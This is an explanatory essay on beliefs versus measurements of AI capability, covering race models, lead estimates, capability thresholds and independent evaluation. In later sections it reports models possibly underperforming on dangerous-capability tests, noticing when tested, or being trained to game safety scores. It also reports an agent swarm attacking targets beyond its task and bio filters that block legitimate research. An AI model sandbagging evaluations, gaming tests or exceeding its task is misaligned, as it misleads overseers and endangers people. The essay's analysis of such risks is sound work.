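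Old test results do more harm when readers don't know they are old. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text was readable, only 21% state whether the reasoning mode was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor also describe an invented but plausible case in which researchers test a small, cheap model without reasoning or web search. The study's abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports this as a failure of AI.

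Beliefs formed this way probably underestimate AI capability, which fits what IST's respondents said about their colleagues. But *Frontier Lag* does not prove this, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests on newer models, which might also have failed them, and did not study what readers concluded. They also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones, so any bias does not come only from pessimists testing worse models.

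### Who gains from a race

AI companies know more about their own models than anyone else, but they also gain when governments believe certain things about China. For example, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI with human-level general abilities. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Transformer adds that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power.

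Other companies have invoked China to argue for whatever they wanted. The head of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US, and his company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would let China take the lead. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports to China and Nvidia wants looser ones, and each says its policy would help America win. We therefore learn little about China's capability when a company invokes China.

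Transformer has interests too. Its article draws on a forthcoming paper, co-written by the article's author, which argues that the race is overstated, and it discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic. But an interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. Although the US Air Force gained from fear of Soviet missiles, only counting the missiles could show that its forecasts were wrong.

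Beliefs about AI capability are harder to check against measurements when the best models are secret. While only Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, an executive who said that AI was more capable than the published scores suggested might well have been right, but an official could not have distinguished that claim from marketing. Secrecy could also make China look closer to the United States than it is. According to a podcast summary by Stellar Moments, Zhipu's founder, Jie Tang, thinks the gap is widening, and that comparisons between open Chinese models and American ones hide this because the best American models remain closed. A summary is weak evidence of his exact words, but he has little commercial reason to praise his rivals, unless he hopes for more government support.

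Figures can also change meaning when people repeat them, even if no one gains from the change. IST's report says that Stanford's index puts the gap between American and Chinese models at "roughly 3 points", but Stanford's figure was 2.7% of an Arena rating, or 39 points.

### A case where researchers measured both

Most of the comparisons so far are between one group's beliefs and the results of a test that someone else ran for another purpose. METR's 2025 trial instead recorded beliefs and results for the same programmers on the same tasks. The programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and nothing since has overturned that result for those programmers and tools.

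A year later, the same belief that AI speeds programmers up was probably true, although METR's follow-up could not measure the speed-up reliably. An official who cites the 2025 trial today as proof that AI slows programmers down makes the same mistake as the abstracts that draw conclusions about all AI from one old model.

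## How do beliefs about a rival's capability change a race?

Governments and companies react to what they believe about a rival, so predicting their actions requires knowing those beliefs, even false ones. Soviet planners in 1960 could not have predicted from their own missile count how many missiles the United States was about to build, because American leaders were reacting to a missile gap that didn't exist. Similarly, DeepSeek's published estimate places its V4 Pro closer to the leading models than CAISI's estimate does. An American official who wants to predict whether DeepSeek will take risks to catch up should start from DeepSeek's estimate, provided the company believes it.

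### Private information and war

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how beliefs about strength can lead to a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. Each would win a war half the time, and fighting would cost each 10. War is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40. But if one state believes it would win 80% of the time, it values war at 70 and rejects any smaller share. The other state still values war at 40 and won't give up more than 60, so they fight.

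Fearon argues that a state often can't credibly show a rival how strong it is. A weak state would also claim to be strong to get a better deal, and real proof might give away a military advantage. By Fearon's account, Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan before the war of 1904, while Japan's general staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing its plans.

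Fearon argues that disagreement about relative strength can explain a war between rational governments only if at least one of them has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Governments with the same information should arrive at similar estimates. AI companies often have both private information and a reason to misrepresent it, since they know what their unreleased models can do and may want to exaggerate it to investors or play it down to regulators.

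Better information would not prevent every war. Fearon also shows that states may fight because a rising power can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. In 1914 Moltke wanted to fight before Russia finished arming, which fits this explanation because he was largely right about Russia's plans.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

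A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. The parameter *µ* reflects how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap *Δ* between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so it can expect a payoff of at most *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore gives up when

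*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up from overtaking, which is *Δ* / *e* or 1, whichever is lower. Suppose enmity (*e*) is 1 and the two best teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, a gap (*Δ*) of 0.2. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the runner-up's capability is only 0.3, the leader chooses complete safety.

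When teams know only their own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With two teams and enmity of 1, a leader with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75 whether its rival is close or far behind. If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose *s* = *µ* / (*en*), up to 1. The table gives the overall chance of disaster under these formulas.

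| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill *µ* | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought developers were close to that state, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Companies that constantly test their models are less ignorant, so the last two columns matter more today. Secrecy is not consistently safer in those columns, because openness raises the risk in the top row but lowers it in the middle row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, an effect their formulas leave out because the model treats enmity as fixed.

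Teams in the model are never wrong about capabilities, but we can use the same example to see what a mistake would do. If the leader overestimates its rival, believing the gap is 0.2 when it is 1.2, it accepts an 80% chance of disaster when it could have had complete safety. If it underestimates its rival, believing the gap is 1.2 when it is 0.2, it chooses complete safety and loses. A runner-up that notices this mistake can win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster is only about 20% and the main harm is to the leader.

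A leader also shouldn't assume that every rival will cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states competing over a risky technology, concludes that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use the technology unless it catches up.

### When openness helps

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager varied how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. For illustration, if this chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × lead)), a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *k* is 1 and 73% when *k* is 10. When *k* is 1, a state gains very little by giving up some safety for a small lead.

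Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead is worth more. Revealing capabilities can lead states to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or harder if they learn that they are close. On balance, open information was safer than private information in their model unless the race was highly decisive. The case for secrecy therefore depends on whether a small lead in AI is worth a great deal. A company that is a month behind can still sell its models, which suggests that a small lead isn't worth that much. But if AI speeds up AI research enough, a small lead could grow into a large one.

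In both models, the teams choose only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop for good, and each learns of the other's stop only after a delay. While a firm that has stopped waits for its rival to notice, the rival takes some of the firm's profits and keeps raising the risk of disaster. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, even though both firms would have stopped if they had seen each other's decisions immediately.

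Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Two firms willing to stop can therefore race to disaster because each has a false belief about the other. More transparency doesn't always help. At medium levels of trust, faster news can tempt each firm to wait until its rival has stopped, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early.

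In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and firms that advance no faster than safety face no risk. But if a firm's progress stays hidden for a time *L*, it can race in secret and gain

lead = (1 − *g*) × *L*

If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and progress stays hidden for six months, the secret lead equals three months of development at full speed.

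Firms that believe racing is more dangerous can tolerate more secrecy from one another and still cooperate. With the profit, discount and safety values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and a constant risk for firms that outrun safety, joint restraint fails however short the lag in observing a rival if the risk is below 0.5 per unit of time. It can survive any lag if the risk is 1 or more. In between, raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 lengthens the longest tolerable lag about sevenfold.

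In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, openness can make teams take more risks because they learn how close they are. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, openness makes speeding up less attractive because a firm can catch a rival that does so.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether fear of disaster deters racing. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it. Because the harm is the same for first and second place, it cancels out when a player compares the two and deters nobody, however large it is. Verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result partly because the runner-up in their model still earns profits, so a firm can let its rival catch up without losing everything.

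### How much room does a lead give?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of agents in an incident at OpenAI attacked targets unrelated to its task. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research.

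In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that keep going will pull ahead. This limit on a slowdown depends on the true lead, but a government can act only on what it believes the lead to be. In the table, a month of slowdown means giving up a month of progress while the rival continues as before.

| True lead | Believed lead | Largest slowdown the leader accepts | Result |
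|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 months | 2 months | The leader loses at least 6 months of possible safety work |
| 2 months | 8 months | 8 months | The rival draws level after 2 months and can end up 6 months ahead |

A leader that is unsure of its lead may use less of it for safety work, even if its best estimate is right. If it estimates its lead at 8 months but thinks it could be as short as 4, it may slow down by only 4 months. Better measurement would then allow more safety work, even if the best estimate stayed the same. The uncertainty is large in practice, as the wide interval around GLM-5.2's ECI score shows.

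The answer also depends on what people count as a lead. Epoch AI compared released models and found an average lead of seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* instead converts America's roughly tenfold advantage in computing power into a lead of one to two years. It concludes that safety measures cost too little to decide the race.

Officials may also want to keep part of the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the US was six to nine months ahead, so "really, every month counts." His figure is close to the published estimates, but how many months the US can give up also depends on how much of the lead it wants to keep. A government that is 8 months ahead and wants to stay 6 months ahead can give up 2 months, while one that wants the largest possible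 lead can give up none. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Amodei's rule assumes that the rival keeps its pace. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, because Chinese companies distill American models and copy methods that work, and would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. It cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

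Suppose the rival loses a fraction *f* of every month that the leader gives up. The lead then shrinks by only 1 − *f* months at a time, and

longest slowdown = lead / (1 − *f*)

With a lead of 8 months and *f* = ½, the leader could slow down by 16 months before the rival drew level. ChinaTalk admits that evidence on distillation is scarce, and nobody has measured *f*, which could also change. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that reduction lasts, China would fall further behind, but it would also have less to lose from an American slowdown.

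### Anthropic's delay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for laws that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called this substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, and half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

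The effect on AI progress as a whole is probably much smaller. In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. A likely reason is that other companies carry on, so someone reaches the same capabilities at nearly the same time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a whole jurisdiction, such as a country, reach a given level of capability, and a single company can do little about that. Amodei's plan therefore includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, although he says some forms of it would need government support for legal reasons.

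A rival will respond to a delay only if it believes the delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the training begin. It still accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, where false statements carry legal risk. This is the kind of evidence that Fearon's argument calls for, because that risk would have given a company that had not delayed a reason not to claim that it had. But a competitor can't tell from the filing how long the delay will last, which Anthropic decides for itself.

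### What tests and indices can change

Independent tests give both sides an estimate of capability that doesn't come from the company being tested. They can correct large mistakes, such as the belief in early 2025 that China had caught up, and reduce the uncertainty that leads a cautious government to give up safety work. But they can also make a highly decisive race more dangerous if they show that two rivals are close.

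Composite indices can't measure a lead that consists of unreleased models nobody outside the companies has tested. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and some evidence suggests that American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese ones do. The ChinaTalk article therefore adds two months to the American lead, as a personal estimate. If that is right, a government that relies on the published figure gives up two months of possible safety work. If a Chinese company were hiding a strong model, the same government might slow down for too long.

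Outsiders learn about a model's capability sooner when testers get access before release. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei says Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June. AISI reported test results for it in April, so outsiders knew something about its capability roughly two months before that period ended.

Amodei wants to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has begun to do. Fudenberg and Koh argue that such evaluators could make restraint easier to sustain because rivals would learn of internal progress sooner. Anthropic has already let METR review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. An index of released models would show this change only after the resulting models came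 out.

Evaluators inside American companies can tell China how fast those companies are moving, but Americans would learn what Chinese developers have in reserve only if Chinese companies admitted evaluators too. The Chinese government would also have to trust whoever reports on the American companies, and it has little reason to trust an American government body such as CAISI.

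## Which picture of capability should guide which decision?

By November 2026 the public had three figures for how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. In August the company had said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In informal polls and interviews reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

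The three figures measure different things, but a board or minister could use any of them to decide whether Anthropic needs tighter safeguards. Decision-makers could follow the best estimate, plan for the high end of the uncertainty range, or give weight to what people believe. They could also ignore summary numbers and test the particular ability that worries them.

### Following the best estimate

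Outsiders can check an estimate that comes with a stated method, as METR did with Anthropic's August statement. The private version of Anthropic's report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

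Nobody can recalculate the staff's 12-fold figure in this way. An earlier survey, in March, asked 130 Anthropic employees how much a new model had raised their output, and the median answer was fourfold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true gain was a little lower.

Setting a limit in advance also makes a bad result harder to explain away. Koessler and colleagues point out that once companies know the risk, they have strong incentives to decide that it is acceptable.

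If a rule uses only the best estimate, a figure just below the limit counts as safe. METR's main measure of Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that required action only at a best estimate of 2 or more would not apply here, although the true figure could easily be 2.5. Defenders of estimates can avoid this problem, and still let outsiders check the calculation, by writing the rule in terms of probability. For example, it could require action if there is at least a 10% chance that the true figure exceeds 2.

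### Assuming the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, want leaders to prepare for AI crises that could come this decade, whether or not they expect much from AI. They cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which upset an American president's plans. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms the events might take. Raman and colleagues recommend similar caution about individual models. They want thresholds with a margin of safety, and prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the safe side.

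This caution has a downside whenever the feared harm doesn't occur. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless, though the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, considers the fear reasonable given what OpenAI knew. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that they also block a good deal of legitimate research. In a statement that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei admits that biologists joke about the filters and that competitors advertise looser ones.

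It can also be unclear which assumption is cautious. A government that assumes the worst about its own companies' models will want to slow them down. If it assumes the worst about a rival's models, it may want to speed up its own, which is the response that leads to disaster in the models of AI races. Anyone who has to rely on AI should worry about the low end of the range, since their worst case is that the system does less than they expect. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) warns that an army with a new autonomous weapon might become overconfident and overextended.

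Chorev and Predd's advice is strongest where preparation costs little and would also help in milder cases. A plan for restoring hospital computers after an AI-led cyberattack, for example, would also help after an ordinary one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of catastrophe forecasts, takes a similar view. It recommends tracing how a disaster could actually happen, and expects the useful measures to be less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose.

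### A decision with numbers

How much weight the high end deserves depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose safeguards for a new model cost 1 unit, say €1 million, and would avert a harm of 50 if the model is over some danger line. If *p* is the chance that it is over the line, the safeguards pay when

50 × *p* > 1, which means *p* > 2%

Suppose also that the line is at 160 on a capability index, and the model's estimated score is 155, with a 90% interval from 150 to 160. The interval is symmetrical, so there is a 5% chance that the true score is above 160. Without safeguards, the expected harm is 5% of 50, or 2.5, so the company should use them even though the central estimate is below the line. The table shows how the answer changes with the width of the interval if errors follow a bell curve.

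| What the decision maker thinks | Chance that the score is above 160 | Expected harm without safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155, interval 145–165 | about 21% | about 10 | Safeguards |
| 155, interval 150–160 | 5% | 2.5 | Safeguards |
| 155, interval 152.5–157.5 | about 0.05% | about 0.03 | No safeguards |
| 145, with complete certainty | 0% | 0 | No safeguards |

The best estimate is the same in the first three rows, so it isn't enough to settle the decision. With the original interval, safeguards are worth their cost for any model whose estimated score is above about 154. This gives the margin of safety that Raman and colleagues ask for, and the costs determine its size. If the harm were only 10, safeguards would be worth their cost only when the chance exceeded 10%, and a company that always planned for the top of the interval would waste money.

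The leader in the last row is certain of a belief about the score and so refuses the safeguards. If the 5% figure is right, this refusal raises the expected cost from 1 to 2.5.

Nobody knows the real harm as precisely as the example assumes. Google DeepMind says its estimates of harm from weapons-related misuse of Gemini 3 Pro are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. But in the example, a 5% chance justifies the safeguards for any harm above 20, so a rough estimate is often sufficient.

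The company could also test for the dangerous ability directly before it decides. Suppose the test costs 0.2 and is always right. The company then needs safeguards in only 5% of cases, and its expected cost falls from 1 to 0.2 + 5% × 1 = 0.25. If the test misses a fifth of the dangerous models, the expected cost rises to 0.74, which is still less than 1. If it misses more than about 30% of them, it is cheaper to skip the test and pay for the safeguards.

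### What beliefs are good for

A capability index can't predict who will support a rule. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. A plan that needs the president's signature has to take his views into account, whatever the index shows. RAND suggests that AI's greatest effect on geopolitics may be our willingness to believe in its power.

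Suppose a strict rule removes 80% of the risk from every developer that follows it, but only 40% of developers believe in the danger enough to comply. A milder rule removes 50% of the risk, and 90% of developers comply. If all developers pose the same risk, the strict rule removes 32% of the total and the milder one 45%. A regulator who ignored the developers' beliefs would choose the strict rule, even though it removes less risk.

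A regulator who follows beliefs risks rewarding whoever is best at spreading them. Even people who study AI professionally can be wrong about it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

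The regulator in the example avoids this danger because it uses beliefs only to forecast compliance and takes its estimate of the risk from elsewhere. The public's values also have a legitimate place. The 5% chance in the worked decision is a question of fact, but somebody has to judge how bad the harm would be and how much inconvenience is worth accepting to avoid it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk, and note that the American nuclear regulator consulted the public when it did so.

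When the measurements are secret, insiders' beliefs can at least be a reason to ask for an independent investigation. thezvi points out that people inside the AI companies had been warning of fast progress for some time, based on information they couldn't publish.

### Testing the ability that matters

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding security flaws. thezvi judged that general access would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic first gave the model to partners who could repair their software and, by Amodei's account, waited for stronger safeguards before a general release. Anthropic could not have used an ECI score to decide which partners to choose or which safeguards to build. Kitchen likewise argues that analysts should assess national power domain by domain.

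OpenAI also judges each dangerous ability separately. In its assessment of two models released in November, reprinted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both reached "Critical" for hacking and "High" for biology and chemistry. Only GPT-6.2 Astra reached "High" for AI self-improvement. An average of the three levels would hide that difference, which matters to someone worried about AI building its successors.

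Separate tests miss any danger that nobody thought to test for, and they become less useful as models approach the top score. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, which made it less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A general index can help with both problems. If a model's overall score jumps, testers know that it may have new abilities, and an index that combines many benchmarks stays useful longer than any one of them. The index can then determine how much testing a model gets, and the test results can determine which safeguards it needs.

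### Thresholds in company policies

Most leading AI companies have turned this approach into rules. A capability threshold describes an ability that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it. Koessler and colleagues found such thresholds in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They would use these thresholds, rather than training compute, to decide whether development or release may go ahead.

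In theory, Koessler and colleagues would prefer a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for instance, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. But AI companies have very few accident records, whereas airlines have decades of them. The researchers therefore recommend that companies first state how much risk they would accept, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and make decisions mainly by testing for those abilities.

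They also found that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* cause a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely this was. This is another form of planning for the high end, and it can make a threshold too strict, because an ability may do little harm if criminals can't access the model or if defences have improved.

A model can cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low, since the warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

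Thresholds constrain a company much less if it can rewrite them. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules, relies on flexible argument and risk reports every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to update a threshold, such as a test that has saturated. But when the company that wants to release a model also redefines the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient.

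### The companies' own indices

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI, and reports results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the organisation that created the ECI, Anthropic adopted Epoch AI's method and added its own tests. At the time of Claude Mythos Preview, AECI covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Because few results link the internal and public data, an AECI score cannot be compared with a published ECI score.

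METR avoided this problem by comparing AECI only with itself:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

If Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, the ratio of the second rate to the first would be 1.9, METR's estimate. The ratio is the same whatever the scale's zero and unit, but it still depends on the relative distances between scores, which are the most fragile part of such an index.

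The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi, who thinks the released models alone could be read as one jump followed by ordinary progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

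Google DeepMind also has an internal capability index. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company said the index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. Less than two months later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI, with speeding up its models' development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

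Both statements could be true. AI may have begun to help more after October, or it may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking to a newspaper at a time when Google wanted to show that it had caught up with its rivals. The index is the better guide to how fast the models had improved by October. But it can't show how much of that improvement came from AI, and nobody outside the company can recalculate it.

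### When a score has consequences

Companies have reason to inflate their results in public rankings, because a high place attracts customers. But they have reason to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities, because a high score can delay a release.

Training to the test, which may explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's uneven results at CAISI, is the best-known way to raise a score. Safety scores have the same weakness. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, in advice to other developers, gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail the people who need help. Anthropic adds that results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions or rearrange the answers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is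 hard to tell whether companies' training has made models safer or merely taught them to game the tests.

An index can also influence what developers build. Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index gave most of its weight to agents and coding, and Google was behind in agentic coding. According to FutureSearch, Google reportedly scrapped and rebuilt Gemini 3.5 Pro because it struggled to improve these skills. The index may have had little influence on that decision, since customers also pay for coding agents. But a company that wanted a better rank would also have had a reason to rebuild the model, and a better rank is no reason to work on abilities that have no benchmark.

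Understated danger is harder to detect, because a low score can come from a weak model, a weak test or a model that holds back. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for harmful actions, but it did not draw out the model's full ability and was therefore less confident in the result. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi recommends treating such a model as if it had passed the test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of noticing when it was being tested. Its scores on some biology tests fell slightly, and thezvi worries that it may have held back.

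None of this shows that a company has deliberately hidden a dangerous ability. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached a higher level for self-improvement. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" presented its private estimate favourably but did not contradict it.

Koessler and colleagues propose ways to make risks harder to understate. Regulators could check the estimates themselves, or companies could give each part of a risk to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much a model helps with the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, multiplying, preparing and releasing the agent. No single assessor could control the total. This doesn't help if all the assessors err in the same direction. If the total is the product of five estimates and each is 20% too low, the total is about a third of the true value.

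### Who does the measuring

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outside examiner can find and the limits of its power. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

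Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their finding therefore depends on an estimate of capability, and a more capable model would need a new assessment even if its behaviour looked the same.

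METR investigated Anthropic's speed in more depth, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it.

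Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR describes. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement.

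Both concerns are reasonable, and a government could largely address them by reading the full report in confidence. thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it. For now, companies decide how much access METR gets. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this arrangement as far from meeting the independence standards for bank examiners, even though Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to that of its employees.

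The same conditions don't have to apply everywhere. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR states that the companies cut nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

### Matching the picture to the decision

A regulator deciding only which models to examine more closely can start with training compute and later use an index to catch capable models trained with little compute. Both filters should err towards overestimating capability, because an unnecessary examination does little harm.

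**Release.** Whether to release a model depends on tests of its dangerous abilities, with a margin for what the tests may have missed. The margin should be wider if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because it can't take them back. If the harm in the worked decision were 200 instead of 50, a chance of only 0.5% would justify safeguards.

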